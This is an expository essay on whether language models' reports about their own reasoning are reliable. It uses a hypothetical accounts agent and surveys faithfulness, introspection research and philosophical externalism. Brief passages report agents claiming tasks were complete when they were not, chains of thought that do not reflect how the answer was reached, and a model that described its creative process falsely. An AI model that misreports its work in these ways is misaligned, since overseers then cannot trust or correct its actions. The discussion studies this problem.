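# The reliability of language models' reports about their own reasoning on external objects

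## What does a model report when it reports on its own reasoning?

When asked why it gave an answer, a language model usually supplies a reason, such as a date in a file or a rule that applied. The model can misstate how it arrived at the answer or which things in the world its reasoning concerned. People who supervise models use these statements to decide whether to let an action stand, and a partly false statement can lead them to fix the wrong thing. For researchers, the statements are easily obtained evidence about processes that are hard to observe directly, but only if someone knows how accurate they are.

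In this subject, words such as "thought" and "concluded" refer to steps in a model's processing and imply nothing about whether the model is conscious.

### Tokens, hidden states and chains of thought

Models work on tokens, pieces of text that are often shorter than a word. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, give the example of a method that splits "Leiden" into "Lei" and "den" but leaves "summer" whole. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector, and passes it up through a stack of layers. Every layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. If h(n) is the vector after layer n and F(n) is the computation in that layer, then

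h(n) = h(n−1) + F(n)(h(n−1)).

These intermediate vectors are the model's hidden states, or activations. The model uses the last one to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

A model's only record of what it did is its context (the text it is given at that moment) and the hidden states it computes from that text. Its parameters, the numbers set during training, do not change while people use it, so van Duijn and colleagues describe it as a function without memory that takes a prompt and returns an answer. A chatbot seems to remember a conversation because the surrounding software puts the earlier messages back into the prompt. A model that has to explain what it did ten minutes ago therefore depends on whatever text the software still supplies.

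A chain of thought is the text a model writes while working towards an answer, before giving it. In 2022 researchers found that prompts with worked examples made models write out intermediate steps, and that these steps improved accuracy, for example from 16% to 47% on GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems. Developers train reasoning models to write such text without these prompts. In one common method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems with checkable answers, and a program gives a positive reward for a correct answer and zero otherwise. In this basic form the reward depends only on the answer, so it does not directly favour steps that accurately record how the model reached it.

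Most users never see the raw chain of thought. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, no setting returns it. Developers can request a summary, which a different model writes, but newer Claude models return no reasoning text by default. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide written for GPT-5.5, describes a similar arrangement. The raw tokens, which range from a few hundred to tens of thousands per response, stay hidden, and developers receive a summary only if they request one. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason for hiding the raw chain of thought. There are exceptions. For example, whoever runs OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models can read their raw chain of thought. But someone who reads "the model's reasoning" in a commercial product is typically reading one model's account of what another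 model wrote. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but readers cannot check this without the original.

### Four kinds of report

In a hypothetical case, an accounts department runs an agent, which is a language model together with the code that builds its prompts and connects it to outside tools. A tool named "ledger" returns the payment record of a customer account. The agent queries account 4417, receives a record with no payment, and marks the account overdue. Later a bookkeeper asks why, and the agent answers, "I concluded that account 4417 was overdue because the ledger showed no payment."

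"Account 4417 is overdue" is a first-order statement, a statement about the world. The agent's answer to the bookkeeper is a second-order report, a statement about its own reasoning. Much of a typical chain of thought is first-order, made up of sentences about things like payments and dates. It becomes a report on the reasoning only when someone treats it as a record of how the model reached its answer, which is easy to do without noticing.

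Second-order reports differ in when the model makes them and in what it has in its context at the time.

Some reports come during the reasoning. The agent might write "I see no payment, so I am going to mark this one overdue" before it does so. Several Claude models can also write short progress updates between tool calls, telling the people watching what they have just found and what they will do next. Anthropic distinguishes these updates from the reasoning itself because the model writes them for a reader.

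Models give other reports after they have finished reasoning, while the chain of thought is still in the context. When the bookkeeper asks about the reasoning, the model can consult that text much as a person consults their own notes. A correct report of this sort may show only that the model can read, and a report based on the text also repeats any errors in it.

A model may also have to report on its reasoning after the software has dropped the chain of thought. It must then work out what its reasoning probably was from the messages, and from the tool's output if the software kept that too. This happens in ordinary use. Older Claude models lose the reasoning of earlier turns once the user sends a new message, while Claude Opus 4.5 and its successors keep it by default. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI says reasoning tokens are discarded between turns of a conversation, although it recommends passing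 them back while the model is in the middle of using tools. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* gives a similar rule, which is to drop the reasoning once the model has given its final answer. In its guide to the newer GPT-6 Astra, however, OpenAI lists persisted reasoning. The agent's answer to the bookkeeper may therefore rest on the original reasoning or on a reconstruction, depending on product settings that the bookkeeper is unlikely to know about.

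The model that reports on a piece of reasoning may not have produced it. If a developer switches a conversation from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5, the second model cannot read the first one's reasoning and the system drops it. If a user then asked "why did you mark this account overdue?", Opus 5.5 would be explaining a decision it did not make. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, point out that any model can receive another model's conversation history and continue as if it were its own. A report that refers to earlier turns may therefore not come from the entity it describes. For this reason, they confined each report in their case studies to a single response.

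The remaining kind of report is a prediction, such as "If the ledger were unavailable, I would ask before marking the account." It describes what the model would do, not a past thought, so an experimenter can check it by making the ledger unavailable and seeing whether the model asks.

### Four claims inside one report

The agent's sentence to the bookkeeper contains at least four assertions, though it sounds like one. They need separate names because different evidence bears on each.

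1. The reference claim: the thought was about account 4417 and this ledger.
2. The occurrence claim: the agent did have a thought to the effect that there was no payment.
3. The causal claim: that thought produced the conclusion.
4. The world claim: the ledger did show no payment.

The world claim is the easiest to isolate. Suppose the record does list a payment, and the agent mistakes the line for an invoice. The agent had the thought, it was about the right account, and it produced the conclusion. Only the statement about the ledger is wrong. Real agents make related errors. Van Duijn and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which agents reported tasks as complete when the state of the computer system showed otherwise, and attribute the fault to a missing check of the claim against the world. The world claim covers only what the ledger shows, not whether the customer has paid. If the customer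 paid yesterday and the ledger is a day behind, all four claims are true even though the account is not overdue.

The causal claim would be false if the agent's instructions included last month's list of late payers, with 4417 on it, and that list alone determined the conclusion. The agent would look up the account, find no payment and report this accurately, but it would have marked the account overdue whatever the record contained. The report would mislead only about the source of the conclusion, and comparing it with the ledger would not reveal this. Someone would have to run the agent again with the list removed, or with a payment in the record, and see whether the conclusion changes. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the same possibility for chains of thought in general, where the model may already have computed its answer by some internal shortcut and then written out steps that did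 not contribute to it.

The occurrence claim is harder to separate from the rest. An agent's surrounding code might mark any account with an empty payment field as overdue and have the model pass the result on. The ledger showed no payment, the missing payment led to the mark, and the episode concerned account 4417, but the model never had the thought it reports. Here the occurrence claim is false and the causal claim true only if "because" is read loosely, as naming the missing payment as the cause. On the strict reading, the thought itself has to produce the result, so both claims are false if the thought never occurred. In an actual case, Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and an account of its creative process. The model said it had "read the poem aloud several times", which it had no means of doing. They regard imitation of the way human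 writers describe their work as by far the most plausible explanation.

The remaining claim is the reference claim. Suppose the company has two branches, each with its own ledger and its own account 4417. When the agent did its work, the tool name "ledger" pointed to the northern branch's records. Overnight an administrator redirects the name to the southern branch's records, and the next morning the agent, with no sign of the change, gives the bookkeeper its report. The southern account 4417 happens to show no payment either. If the agent's words now refer to the southern account, the report says that the agent was thinking about the southern customer when it was thinking about the northern one. The report's other claims can still be true, provided that the occurrence claim requires only a thought in those words and not a thought about that particular account.

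The conclusion depends on the "if" in this case. The agent's words may still stand for the northern account, because they are tied to the earlier conversation, and then the report is true. Which answer is correct depends on what gives words their referents, the things in the world they are about, and in particular on externalism, the view that surroundings and history help to fix what a thought is about. The case is a philosophical thought experiment, not a measurement. It matters because the model's text could be identical whether the report is true or false.

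### Faithfulness, introspection and privileged access

Three terms recur in research on self-reports, and none of them covers all four claims.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated line of reasoning matches what actually produced the answer. Van Duijn and colleagues define it causally, as the degree to which the stated reasoning is responsible for the output. It mainly concerns the causal claim, but it also involves the occurrence claim, because a step must take place before it can have effects. It does not concern whether the ledger showed a payment, so an agent that misreads the record but reports its reasoning exactly is still perfectly faithful.

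Introspection means reporting one's own state on the basis of that state rather than outside evidence. Authors disagree about what more it requires. Comșa and Shanahan count a model's report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state to the report. In their positive example, Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote a sentence about elephants and then judged from it whether its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses tokens, was high or low. It answered "low" after writing a plain sentence at a low temperature and "high" after writing an extravagant one at a high temperature. It was not always right, but when it was, the temperature had shaped the sentence and the sentence had led to the report, which meets their definition.

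*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), a study from Anthropic, sets four criteria for a model's description of its internal state. The description must be accurate. It must also be grounded, which means that a different internal state would have led to a different description. A model that correctly describes itself as a transformer, the standard design for language models, may simply be repeating its training, which would make the description accurate but ungrounded. The third criterion, which the temperature reports fail, is that the state must influence the description internally rather than through text the model has already written. Finally, the model must in some way register the state as its own before reporting it. Lindsey explains this last criterion with a model whose neurons an experimenter stimulates so that it tends to say "love". Asked what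 it is thinking about, the model begins "I am thinking about", and the next word comes out as "love". The sentence is true and causally connected to the state, but the model may not have recognised the state before the word appeared. Lindsey concedes that his experiments give only indirect evidence on this criterion.

Whether the bookkeeper's answer counts as introspection depends on the definition. If the agent reread its own chain of thought to produce the answer, the answer may be accurate and useful, but it does not demonstrate introspection by Lindsey's criteria. Under either definition, introspection bears mainly on the occurrence claim. It can also bear on the causal claim if the model has some access to its own mechanisms. It cannot settle the world claim, because the ledger is not an internal state. Philosophers have long disputed whether it can settle the reference claim, because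 if a thinker's surroundings help determine what a thought is about, introspection may not be enough to find out.

Privileged access is a way of knowing one's own states that is more reliable or takes less effort than any available to an outside observer. On the traditional view, people have it because their minds are directly present to them, while everyone else must infer their states from what they say and do. Comșa and Shanahan contrast this with the view, held by a number of writers, that people work out their own states in much the same way as they work out other people's. Psychological experiments from the 1970s give this second view some support, because participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes.

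Researchers can test this question for a language model by checking whether it describes or predicts itself better than a second model that has seen the same record of the first model's behaviour. A model could introspect and still fail this test, because its reports might depend on its hidden states in the way Lindsey requires, and an observer with the behavioural record, or with instruments that read those states, might do equally well. In the ledger example, any privilege would apply to the occurrence claim and perhaps to the causal claim, while its application to the reference claim is again in dispute. It would not apply to the world claim, since the bookkeeper can open the ledger too, and the tool's log is better evidence of what the tool returned than the agent's recollection.

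## What makes a model's words refer to things in the world?

Whether the agent told the bookkeeper the truth about account 4417 depends on which account its words referred to after the administrator redirected the tool, and the text alone does not determine that. Many philosophers who ask whether language models refer to anything start from externalism, whose main arguments date from the 1970s and do not concern computers.

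### Water, arthritis and Richard Feynman

Hilary Putnam attacked a pair of assumptions he found in the older theory of meaning. The first is that a speaker's psychological state fixes what a word means, and the second is that the meaning fixes the word's extension, the things it applies to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* sets out his argument.

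1. Somewhere there is a planet, Twin Earth, that matches Earth except that the liquid its inhabitants call "water" consists of another compound, XYZ, instead of H2O.
2. Everyone on Earth has a duplicate there, identical down to the last molecule and with the same history of behaviour.
3. The year is 1750, and nobody on either planet knows enough chemistry to tell the liquids apart.
4. Even so, "water" refers to H2O when people on Earth use it and to XYZ when their duplicates do.
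5. The duplicates share a psychological state, but their words have different extensions. If meaning fixes extension, then psychological state does not fix meaning.

The argument depends on step 4. Putnam argued that "water" means, in effect, whatever is the same liquid as the stuff around here, so its referent depends on where the speaker is. Eddy Zemach objected that nobody in 1750 could have singled out H2O by pointing at a pond, and that Putnam had just stipulated the result. Experimental philosophers found that people's intuitions about such cases differed. The argument is influential nonetheless, and Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge soon extended it from words to thoughts. If they are right, the duplicates also think about different liquids.

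Burge applied the same method to words whose definitions depend on a community. Bert wrongly believes he has arthritis in his thigh, and his doctor corrects him because arthritis affects only the joints. Ernie is physically and behaviourally the same as Bert, but in his community "arthritis" covers a disease of joints and muscles, so his doctor has nothing to correct. Burge concludes that Bert has beliefs about arthritis and Ernie does not, although nothing inside them differs. Critics reply that Bert's odd inferences are evidence that he has a nonstandard notion, "tharthritis", which Ernie shares. Burge grants that people who only partly understand a word have some such notion, but he does not say how much Bert must understand to count as having the standard one too.

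"Overdue" is a word of this social kind, because whether an account is overdue depends on payment terms and accounting practice. If Burge's view applies to models, an agent that slightly misunderstands the term still makes claims about overdue accounts, though some of those claims are false.

Saul Kripke rejected the theory that a name refers to whoever fits the description a speaker associates with it. Someone who has heard of Richard Feynman only as a famous physicist, and could not tell him from his colleague Murray Gell-Mann, can still talk about Feynman. In Kripke's picture, parents name a baby, other people learn the name from them, and it passes from speaker to speaker in a chain that leads back to the person named. Each person who receives the name must also intend to use it for the same person as the speaker they heard it from. Someone who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to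 a pet aardvark does not meet this condition. Much of the argument about whether language models' words refer concerns this condition.

### Do a language model's words refer?

The best-known argument that a model trained only on text cannot connect its words to the world comes from the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. In 2020 they imagined a superintelligent octopus that learns English by eavesdropping on people on land. It might learn to imitate their use of "coconut" perfectly, but it cannot connect the word to coconuts because it has never been on land. They argue that a text-only model is in the same position because it has only the forms of words. If their argument also applies to reference, the agent's phrase "account 4417" refers to nothing until the bookkeeper interprets it as referring to something, and the agent's report cannot be wrong about which account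 it concerned.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reply with a contrast adapted from Putnam. Ants crossing the sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, a logic student, texts the same sentence to a friend after reading it in a one-sentence article, which is his only source of information about Peano. The sentence is false, since Gödel proved the result. Luke has still said something about Peano, while the ants have said nothing. Neither experience nor knowledge explains the difference, because Luke has no experience of Peano and could not tell him from Gödel. On Mandelkern and Linzen's account, Luke refers to Peano because he took the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. A model trained on the same article receives the name with the same history.

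This reply answers only part of the octopus argument. Bender and Koller mainly argued that a system cannot learn what words mean from form alone, and Mandelkern and Linzen acknowledge that they are asking a different question. The octopus might send messages about coconuts while knowing nothing about them.

The reply also works only if a model belongs to the community in the way Luke does. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models can have the intention Kripke requires. They note that it cannot be very demanding, since small children refer to things without any clear idea of a speech community. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, regards the intention as indispensable to Kripke's account and doubts that models have it. He also argues that a word's history is too coarse to determine what the word refers to. Every sample of water that people have named contained oxygen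 as well as H2O, so the history of "water" leads back to both. Something else must explain why the word refers to the compound. Deferring to chemists does not obviously help, because what they count as water varies with the task.

The oxygen problem, however, concerns how a word got its referent, and it is as serious for people as for models. If human usage has somehow settled on H2O, a model that inherits the word does not have to fix its referent again. So the objection about intention is the one that matters here. Ostertag accepts that nothing in principle prevents models' outputs from referring if models have referential intentions, or if reference does not require deference to other people's usage.

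Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, tries to meet the condition while assuming that models have no mental states. He argues that people mostly use names automatically, so once a speaker has a name, it keeps its referent unless the speaker intends to use it differently. But when a speaker first picks up a name from others, something must ensure that it keeps the referent it had for them. In people this is an intention, and in a model it is the design, because developers train the model to use words as the people who wrote its training text used them. Koch extends the argument from names to natural kinds such as gold and social kinds such as money. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, calls this reliance on the causal theory needlessly controversial and proposes an alternative inspired by J. L. Austin, a philosopher who studied what people do in speaking.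 Koch has since defended the Kripkean version.

Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, disputes the claim about training. He argues that a model uses posts as data on which words tend to follow which, not as sentences about people, much as someone might count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without caring what Kant meant. On his view, no chain of communication runs through this process. He supports this partly with ChatGPT's description of how it works, which is weak evidence because ChatGPT attributed the accuracy of such descriptions to published documentation, not to any view of its inner states. His point about prediction does not need that support, but it may not refute Koch. The statistics for "Peano" depend on people having used the name for Peano, and Koch can say that the chain requires only this dependence. Wheeler himself holds that an accidental duplicate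 of a model, never trained on human writing, would not state truths.

Wheeler still thinks that a model's sentences are true or false, because of what its designers meant it to do. A thermostat's display of 70.3 degrees is true or false, even though the thermostat intends nothing, because its makers built it to show the temperature. Developers likewise build a language model to give true answers to questions. This explains well why a model's errors count as errors, but it explains less well why a word has one referent rather than another, since the general aim of giving true answers isn't about anyone in particular. Wheeler suggests that the model picks out a name's bearer by means of very detailed descriptions, but Kripke's objection applies to these descriptions too. If most of the training text wrongly credited Peano with Gödel's theorem, the best-fitting description for "Peano" might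 pick out Gödel.

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, start with SmartCredit, a neural network that produces only numbers. A bank rejects Lucie's mortgage application because SmartCredit gave her a score of 550, and she asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. Showing her every weight in the network wouldn't answer her question. A better answer is that programmers trained the network on millions of old cases that human assessors had scored. With other training data, the same program might have ended up rating people's political affiliation. Cappelen and Dever conclude that the content of AI outputs needs an externalist explanation, but they think the existing theories are modelled too closely on people. They propose to remove the "contingent and parochial features of human communication" from these theories and keep the more general pattern.

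Koch makes a move of this kind by replacing intention with design. The method is attractive because theories written for people could hardly have mentioned neural networks. Its weakness is that someone has to decide which features are parochial. On Ostertag's reading of Kripke, a name's reference is partly grounded in the intention to preserve it, so anyone who treats that intention as parochial departs from Kripke's view. Ostertag leaves open whether a theory without that requirement could succeed. Mandelkern and Linzen think the standard theories may fit language models without such changes.

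Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, asks what a thinker could think about if it had no senses and only received and produced language. He argues that it could think about Barack Obama after reading enough sentences about him, much as people come to think about strangers from newspapers, because Obama is part of what caused the word "Obama" to reach it. It would only partly grasp "red". He then imagines one such thinker on Earth and a physically identical one on Twin Earth. Both process the same strings containing "water", but one refers to H2O and the other to XYZ. If language models refer at all, Chalmers sees no obvious reason why their referents could not depend on the environment in the same way. That condition matters because he rebuts only the argument from missing senses and leaves aside other objections, such as that models lack consciousness or communicative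 intent.

The case for inherited reference seems stronger than the case for denying reference, mainly because people can refer to things they know very little about. But Koch, like Mandelkern and Linzen, defends a claim about words and distinguishes it from the claim that the model itself refers to anything. Their arguments would imply that the words "account 4417" in the agent's written chain of thought refer to the account. The report to the bookkeeper, though, is about a thought, and it would take a further argument to show that the hidden states behind the words are about the same account.

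### Training text, conversation and live tools

This debate mostly concerns words a model learned in training. A deployed agent also uses words whose referents come from the conversation or the tools its operators have connected.

Familiar names and kind terms, such as "Denmark" or "water", get their referents from the model's training text. If the inheritance view is right, those referents depend on what the writers of that text were using the words to refer to. Ordinary use of the model does not change how those writers used the words.

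In a conversation, a model's uses of expressions such as "this file" and "she" get their referents from the user. In an example from Chalmers, a speaker who can see someone says that "that person" is hungry, and a system without sight can reply about "that person" and mean the same one. A user can also tell a chatbot that "Napoleon" is now the name of an aardvark. Koch notes that most current models are not trained on their prompts, so a referent introduced in one chat does not carry over to others.

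In the ledger case, reference comes from live tools. Somebody connected the name "ledger" to a particular set of records, and that connection determines which customer "account 4417" refers to. Wheeler describes a similar case. He and his son, both called Samuel, share an email account, and their bank sends automatic messages addressed to "SAMUEL". Each message refers to only one of them, although no person at the bank has either man in mind. The form that one of them filled in and the system that processed it determine which Samuel the message refers to. If someone swapped the two customer records behind the messages, the same words would refer to the other Samuel.

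The same exchange is possible for the agent. Suppose it runs twice with the same weights (the model's parameters), the same prompt and the same random choices of tokens. In one run "ledger" leads to the northern branch's records, and in the other to the southern branch's. Both branches return an identical record for account 4417, with no payment. Let θ be the weights, c the whole text in the context, s the random choices and E the connection between the tool's name and a set of records. Then

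output = f(θ, c, s)

referent = g(output, E).

Normally E would affect the output too, because different ledgers return different records and so change c. In this case the records match, so c, the hidden states and the output are identical in both runs, and the agent writes "Account 4417 is overdue" each time. If the northern customer has not paid, but the southern customer paid yesterday and nobody has entered the payment, the sentence is true in the northern run and false in the southern one. Someone who examined only the weights, the hidden states and the text could not tell which run was which.

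This conclusion follows from how a model computes, together with an externalist view of reference, not from an experiment. The situation has the same structure as Twin Earth, but it requires only what any office has, and an administrator can create it by editing one setting.

Words from other sources can also refer to different things while the text stays the same. Two users might paste in the same message about different women called Maria, and the words Chalmers's twins learned in training refer to different things for each twin. Only words from tools can change what they refer to partway through one model's conversation, with no sign of the change in the context.

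In the original case, the redirection came between the agent's work and its report, and the theories disagree about which account the report refers to. On Kripke's picture, the morning report still refers to the northern account because it takes "account 4417" from the earlier text. Gareth Evans held that a name refers to the dominant source of the information people associate with it. Koch explains that this lets a referent change without anyone intending it. On such a view, the phrase refers to the northern account at first and might come to refer to the southern one as southern records accumulate. Philosophers study this kind of gradual change as slow switching. If the company's standing arrangement determines the referent, as the bank's does for the two Samuels, the phrase may refer to the southern account immediately.

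### Narrow content

Internalism, the alternative to externalism, holds that the content of a thought depends only on the thinker's internal state. Internalists call such content narrow, and content that depends partly on the environment wide. Their best evidence is that duplicates on Earth and Twin Earth reason and behave alike, which suggests that the duplicates share something that a list of referents leaves out.

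Chalmers (2002), in *The Components of Content*, accepts what Putnam showed about reference and argues that thoughts have narrow content as well. He defines narrow content as a function that takes scenarios as inputs. A scenario is a complete way the world might be, with one individual and one time marked as the thinker's own position. The marking is needed because a world might contain H2O on one planet and XYZ on another, and the thinker has to know which planet is home. For a whole thought, the output is a truth-value. The thought is true at a scenario if it would be irrational to accept that the scenario is actual and still deny the thought. For a single concept, the output is whatever the concept picks out in that scenario, so "water" gives H2O for a scenario like Earth and XYZ for one like Twin Earth. The duplicates on Earth and Twin Earth share this function but refer to different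 liquids because they live in different scenarios.

Applied to the agent, which is an extension of Chalmers's theory beyond the thinkers he discusses, the function for "ledger" looks like this:

ledger(scenario with the northern connection) = the northern records

ledger(scenario with the southern connection) = the southern records.

The function is the same in both runs of the agent, and the actual connection determines which value applies.

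In 2002 Chalmers conceded that no account of narrow content, the content fixed inside the head, had won wide acceptance. A common objection was that such content cannot be true or false, because Twin Earth shows that truth depends on the surroundings. Chalmers avoids this objection by treating narrow content as a function that gives a truth-value for every scenario. His definition is hard to apply to language models because it relies on what a thinker would be irrational to deny, and it is unclear what that means for a system whose answers may change with the wording of a question. A model's function for a word like "elm" may also contain little more than "whatever people around here call an elm".

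If models do have narrow content, a model could report it accurately without checking its surroundings. The agent could say, "I marked the account overdue because the record that came back under the name 'ledger' showed no payment." That sentence is true in both runs and remains true after the redirection. To learn which customer to telephone, the bookkeeper also needs a branch code in the record or the log of the tool's connections. The model may also be unable to report its narrow content, even though that content is internal, because a hidden state can determine a thought's content without influencing what the model later says about it.

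## Can a thinker know what its thoughts are about without examining its surroundings?

If the agent's words came to refer to a different customer overnight, nothing in its context would show this. People may be in a similar position, and philosophers have worried about it since Putnam described Twin Earth. They disagree about whether externalism is compatible with the claim that people can know what they are thinking "from the armchair", that is, through introspection, memory and reasoning, without investigating their surroundings. Compatibilists think both can be true, and incompatibilists deny it.

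The claim that a thinker can know its own thoughts without examining its surroundings is fairly modest. Descartes held that people could be neither wrong about their present thoughts nor unaware of them, and few philosophers now agree. According to Boghossian (1989), in *Content and Self-Knowledge*, people still know their own thoughts in a different way from how others know them. Someone who thinks "Even lousy composers sometimes write great arias" knows at once that she has thought it, before she has said or done anything from which someone else could infer it.

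### McKinsey's argument

In 1991 Michael McKinsey argued that the two claims together would make it absurdly easy to learn about the world. His example is Oscar, an ordinary English speaker. Let E be the condition that, according to externalism, the environment must meet for Oscar to have thoughts about water. E might be, for instance, that water exists.

1. Oscar can know from the armchair that he is thinking that water is wet.
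2. If externalism is true, Oscar can know from the armchair that if he is thinking that water is wet, then E.
3. He can deduce E from these two pieces of knowledge, and so he can know E from the armchair.
4. But nobody can know E from the armchair, because E concerns the outside world.
5. So either externalism is false or Oscar cannot know his own thought from the armchair.

Davies (2003), in *The problem of armchair knowledge*, restates this as three claims that cannot all be true: Oscar can know what he is thinking without examining his surroundings, his thought implies that water exists, and nobody can know that water exists without examining their surroundings. Hardly anyone keeps the first two claims and rejects the third, because that would mean accepting that introspection can prove that water exists.

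Many compatibilists reply that people can discover any link between thoughts about water and the environment only by empirical work. Some necessary links do require such work. For example, wherever water is wet, H2O is wet, but chemists had to discover that. McKinsey's argument needs a stronger link, which MIT OpenCourseWare notes on the argument call conceptual implication. P conceptually implies Q if someone can know without empirical work that if P is true, Q is true. McKinsey answers that a weaker link would make externalism trivial, because Oscar's thought also necessarily requires that Oscar was born, and philosophers did not need the Twin Earth thought experiment to establish that. His opponents say the requirement they mean is not trivial, because it is specific to the content of the thought, as the existence of water would be.

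*Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) describes a more basic objection from Anthony Brueckner. The Twin Earth story assumes that contact with water is enough to give Oscar thoughts about water and that contact with XYZ is not. It doesn't follow that he needs contact with water to have them, since he might have learned the word from other people. Burge pointed out that even a solitary thinker on a planet without water might acquire the concept by theorizing about H2O molecules.

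Incompatibilists responded by weakening E. Perhaps Oscar can know only that either water exists or there is a community with the concept of water. Jessica Brown added a condition to exclude the solitary theorist. Noordhof's *Outsmarting the McKinsey-Brown Argument* states it in the premise that a person can know that E holds, without examining her surroundings, if she has thoughts using a concept and is agnostic about when the concept applies. This excludes the solitary theorist because a person who has no theory about what water is cannot have got the concept by theorising.

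Brown supported this with an example in which Oscar can pick out ordinary sofas but has no view on whether a broad, overstuffed armchair is one. With no community to settle the question, there would be no fact about whether his concept covers the armchair. Brian McLaughlin and Michael Tye replied that this would only make his concept vague, as many people's concepts are. Brown then restricted the argument to concepts that are not vague, but later conceded that Oscar could not tell by reflection alone whether he met the revised condition. In a later paper, McKinsey reports McLaughlin and Tye's view that McKinsey's argument has a correct general form but no correct instances.

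This seems the best reply to McKinsey. His argument works only if a thinker can learn by reflection alone that her environment must contain some particular thing, and every candidate so far has met a plausible counterexample. The argument is a greater threat to externalists who rely on a causal theory of content, because on such theories, thinking about water usually requires contact with it, if only through other speakers. Even then, the argument works only if they can know the causal theory without empirical evidence, which is contentious.

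Martin Davies and Crispin Wright are willing to grant that Oscar knows both premises without examining his surroundings, but they deny that deducing E from them gives him a reason to believe E. Suppose a driver sees that the fuel gauge reads full, concludes that the tank is full, and infers that the gauge is not wrongly reading full. Her reasoning is valid, but she hasn't tested the gauge, because she relied on it for her premise. In Davies and Wright's terms, her warrant for the premise does not transmit to the conclusion. Davies thinks Oscar's deduction is similar. If Oscar accepts that thoughts about water require water, and seriously doubts that water exists, he should also doubt that he is having such a thought. He can accept that he is having one only if he already takes water's existence for granted.

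Wright argues that judgments about one's own thoughts, like ordinary perceptual judgments, are warranted by default unless there is a particular reason for doubt. When Oscar relies on this default warrant, he assumes that he is not on what Boghossian later called Dry Earth, where the apparent water is a hologram and the word "water" refers to nothing.

This explains why nobody could discover water by McKinsey's deduction. It explains less well how Oscar can know what he is thinking without examining his surroundings if his knowledge depends on an assumption about the world. Wright answers that Oscar has a default warrant for that assumption too. Brown and others object that a warrant to believe in water without looking is very close to what McKinsey found absurd. Wright can reply that this warrant is weak, since it disappears as soon as a serious doubt arises. Davies need not take a position,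 because the deduction gives Oscar no new reason to believe in water whether or not he already has one.

Other philosophers deny that people can know what their thoughts are about without empirical evidence. Pierre Jacob finds externalism more plausible than anything philosophers believe about introspection, and he thinks it a mistake to reject externalism to preserve those beliefs. Gilbert Ryle held that people learn about their own minds by observing their behaviour, but this cannot explain how someone knows the thought about composers, which has not yet affected behaviour. Peter Carruthers's more recent theory allows for a wider range of evidence. He argues that people attribute thoughts to themselves by interpreting sensory input, including signals from inside their own bodies, and some psychological research supports him. Bill Brewer reaches a similar conclusion from a theory of concepts.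 If having the concept of water requires being able to identify water by perception, then Oscar's knowledge of his thought already depends on his knowledge that water exists.

Even if a thinker must examine its surroundings to know what its thoughts are about, it may still know its own thoughts better than others do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McKinsey's argument threatens the idea that Oscar has a special method for knowing his thoughts, one that others lack. But he could use the same kind of method as everyone else and still have privileged access in the sense of more reliable knowledge, for instance because he has observed more of his own behaviour than they have.

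### Slow switching

A different worry is that Oscar cannot tell a thought about water from a thought about the liquid on Twin Earth, which philosophers call twin water or "twater". Boghossian starts with a version of this worry that he considers too quick. On this version, Oscar can know that he is thinking about water only if he knows that he is not thinking about twin water. Which liquid he is thinking about depends on his surroundings, so he would have to investigate them. But to know something, a person doesn't usually have to rule out every alternative. Someone can know by looking that she has a dime in her hand, even if she couldn't distinguish it from every imaginable counterfeit, because she needs to exclude only the relevant alternatives, and counterfeits are normally not among them.

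In 1988 Burge described a case in which the twin thought does seem relevant. Someone repeatedly moves Oscar between Earth and Twin Earth without his knowledge, leaving him in each place long enough to acquire the local concepts. Just after he arrives on Twin Earth, his word "water" still refers to H2O. As he drinks XYZ and talks about it with his neighbours, the word gradually comes to refer to XYZ. Nothing feels different to him. If someone told him about the moves decades later, he could not work out when he had been on each planet by comparing his thoughts.

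Boghossian argues that Oscar in this situation does not know what he is thinking. Whether an alternative is relevant depends on a person's actual circumstances, which she may know nothing about. In a town full of counterfeit dimes, she does not know by looking that her dime is real, even if she has never heard of counterfeiting. Oscar would similarly have to rule out the twin thought, and the evidence he needs to do so is in his environment.

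Boghossian argues that introspection cannot supply evidence of what a thought is about. He imagines coins of identical metal, size and design whose value depends on which mint made them, so nobody could tell a coin's value by examining it. If externalism is true, a thought's content likewise depends on the thinker's relations to its surroundings, which introspection does not reveal.

Narrow content may not solve the problem. On the functionalist accounts Boghossian considers, a thought's causal role determines its narrow content. That role includes the behaviour and further thoughts it tends to produce. Introspection does not reveal this role, just as it does not reveal the chemistry of a lake, so he concludes that internalists of this kind face the same difficulty as externalists. An internalist who defines narrow content differently, as Chalmers does, would need a separate argument that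 people can know it. Boghossian treats his result as a paradox, because plausible premises lead to the conclusion that people are ignorant of their own minds, which he cannot accept.

### Judgments that make themselves true

Burge thinks the problem comes from treating self-knowledge too much like perception. He considers judgments such as "I am thinking, with this very thought, that water is wet." Oscar cannot make this judgment without thinking that water is wet, and that is all he claims to be doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* compares making the judgment to writing a sentence. Anyone who writes "I am thinking that water is wet" has also written "water is wet". The judgment contains the thought it is about, so it is true whenever anyone makes it.

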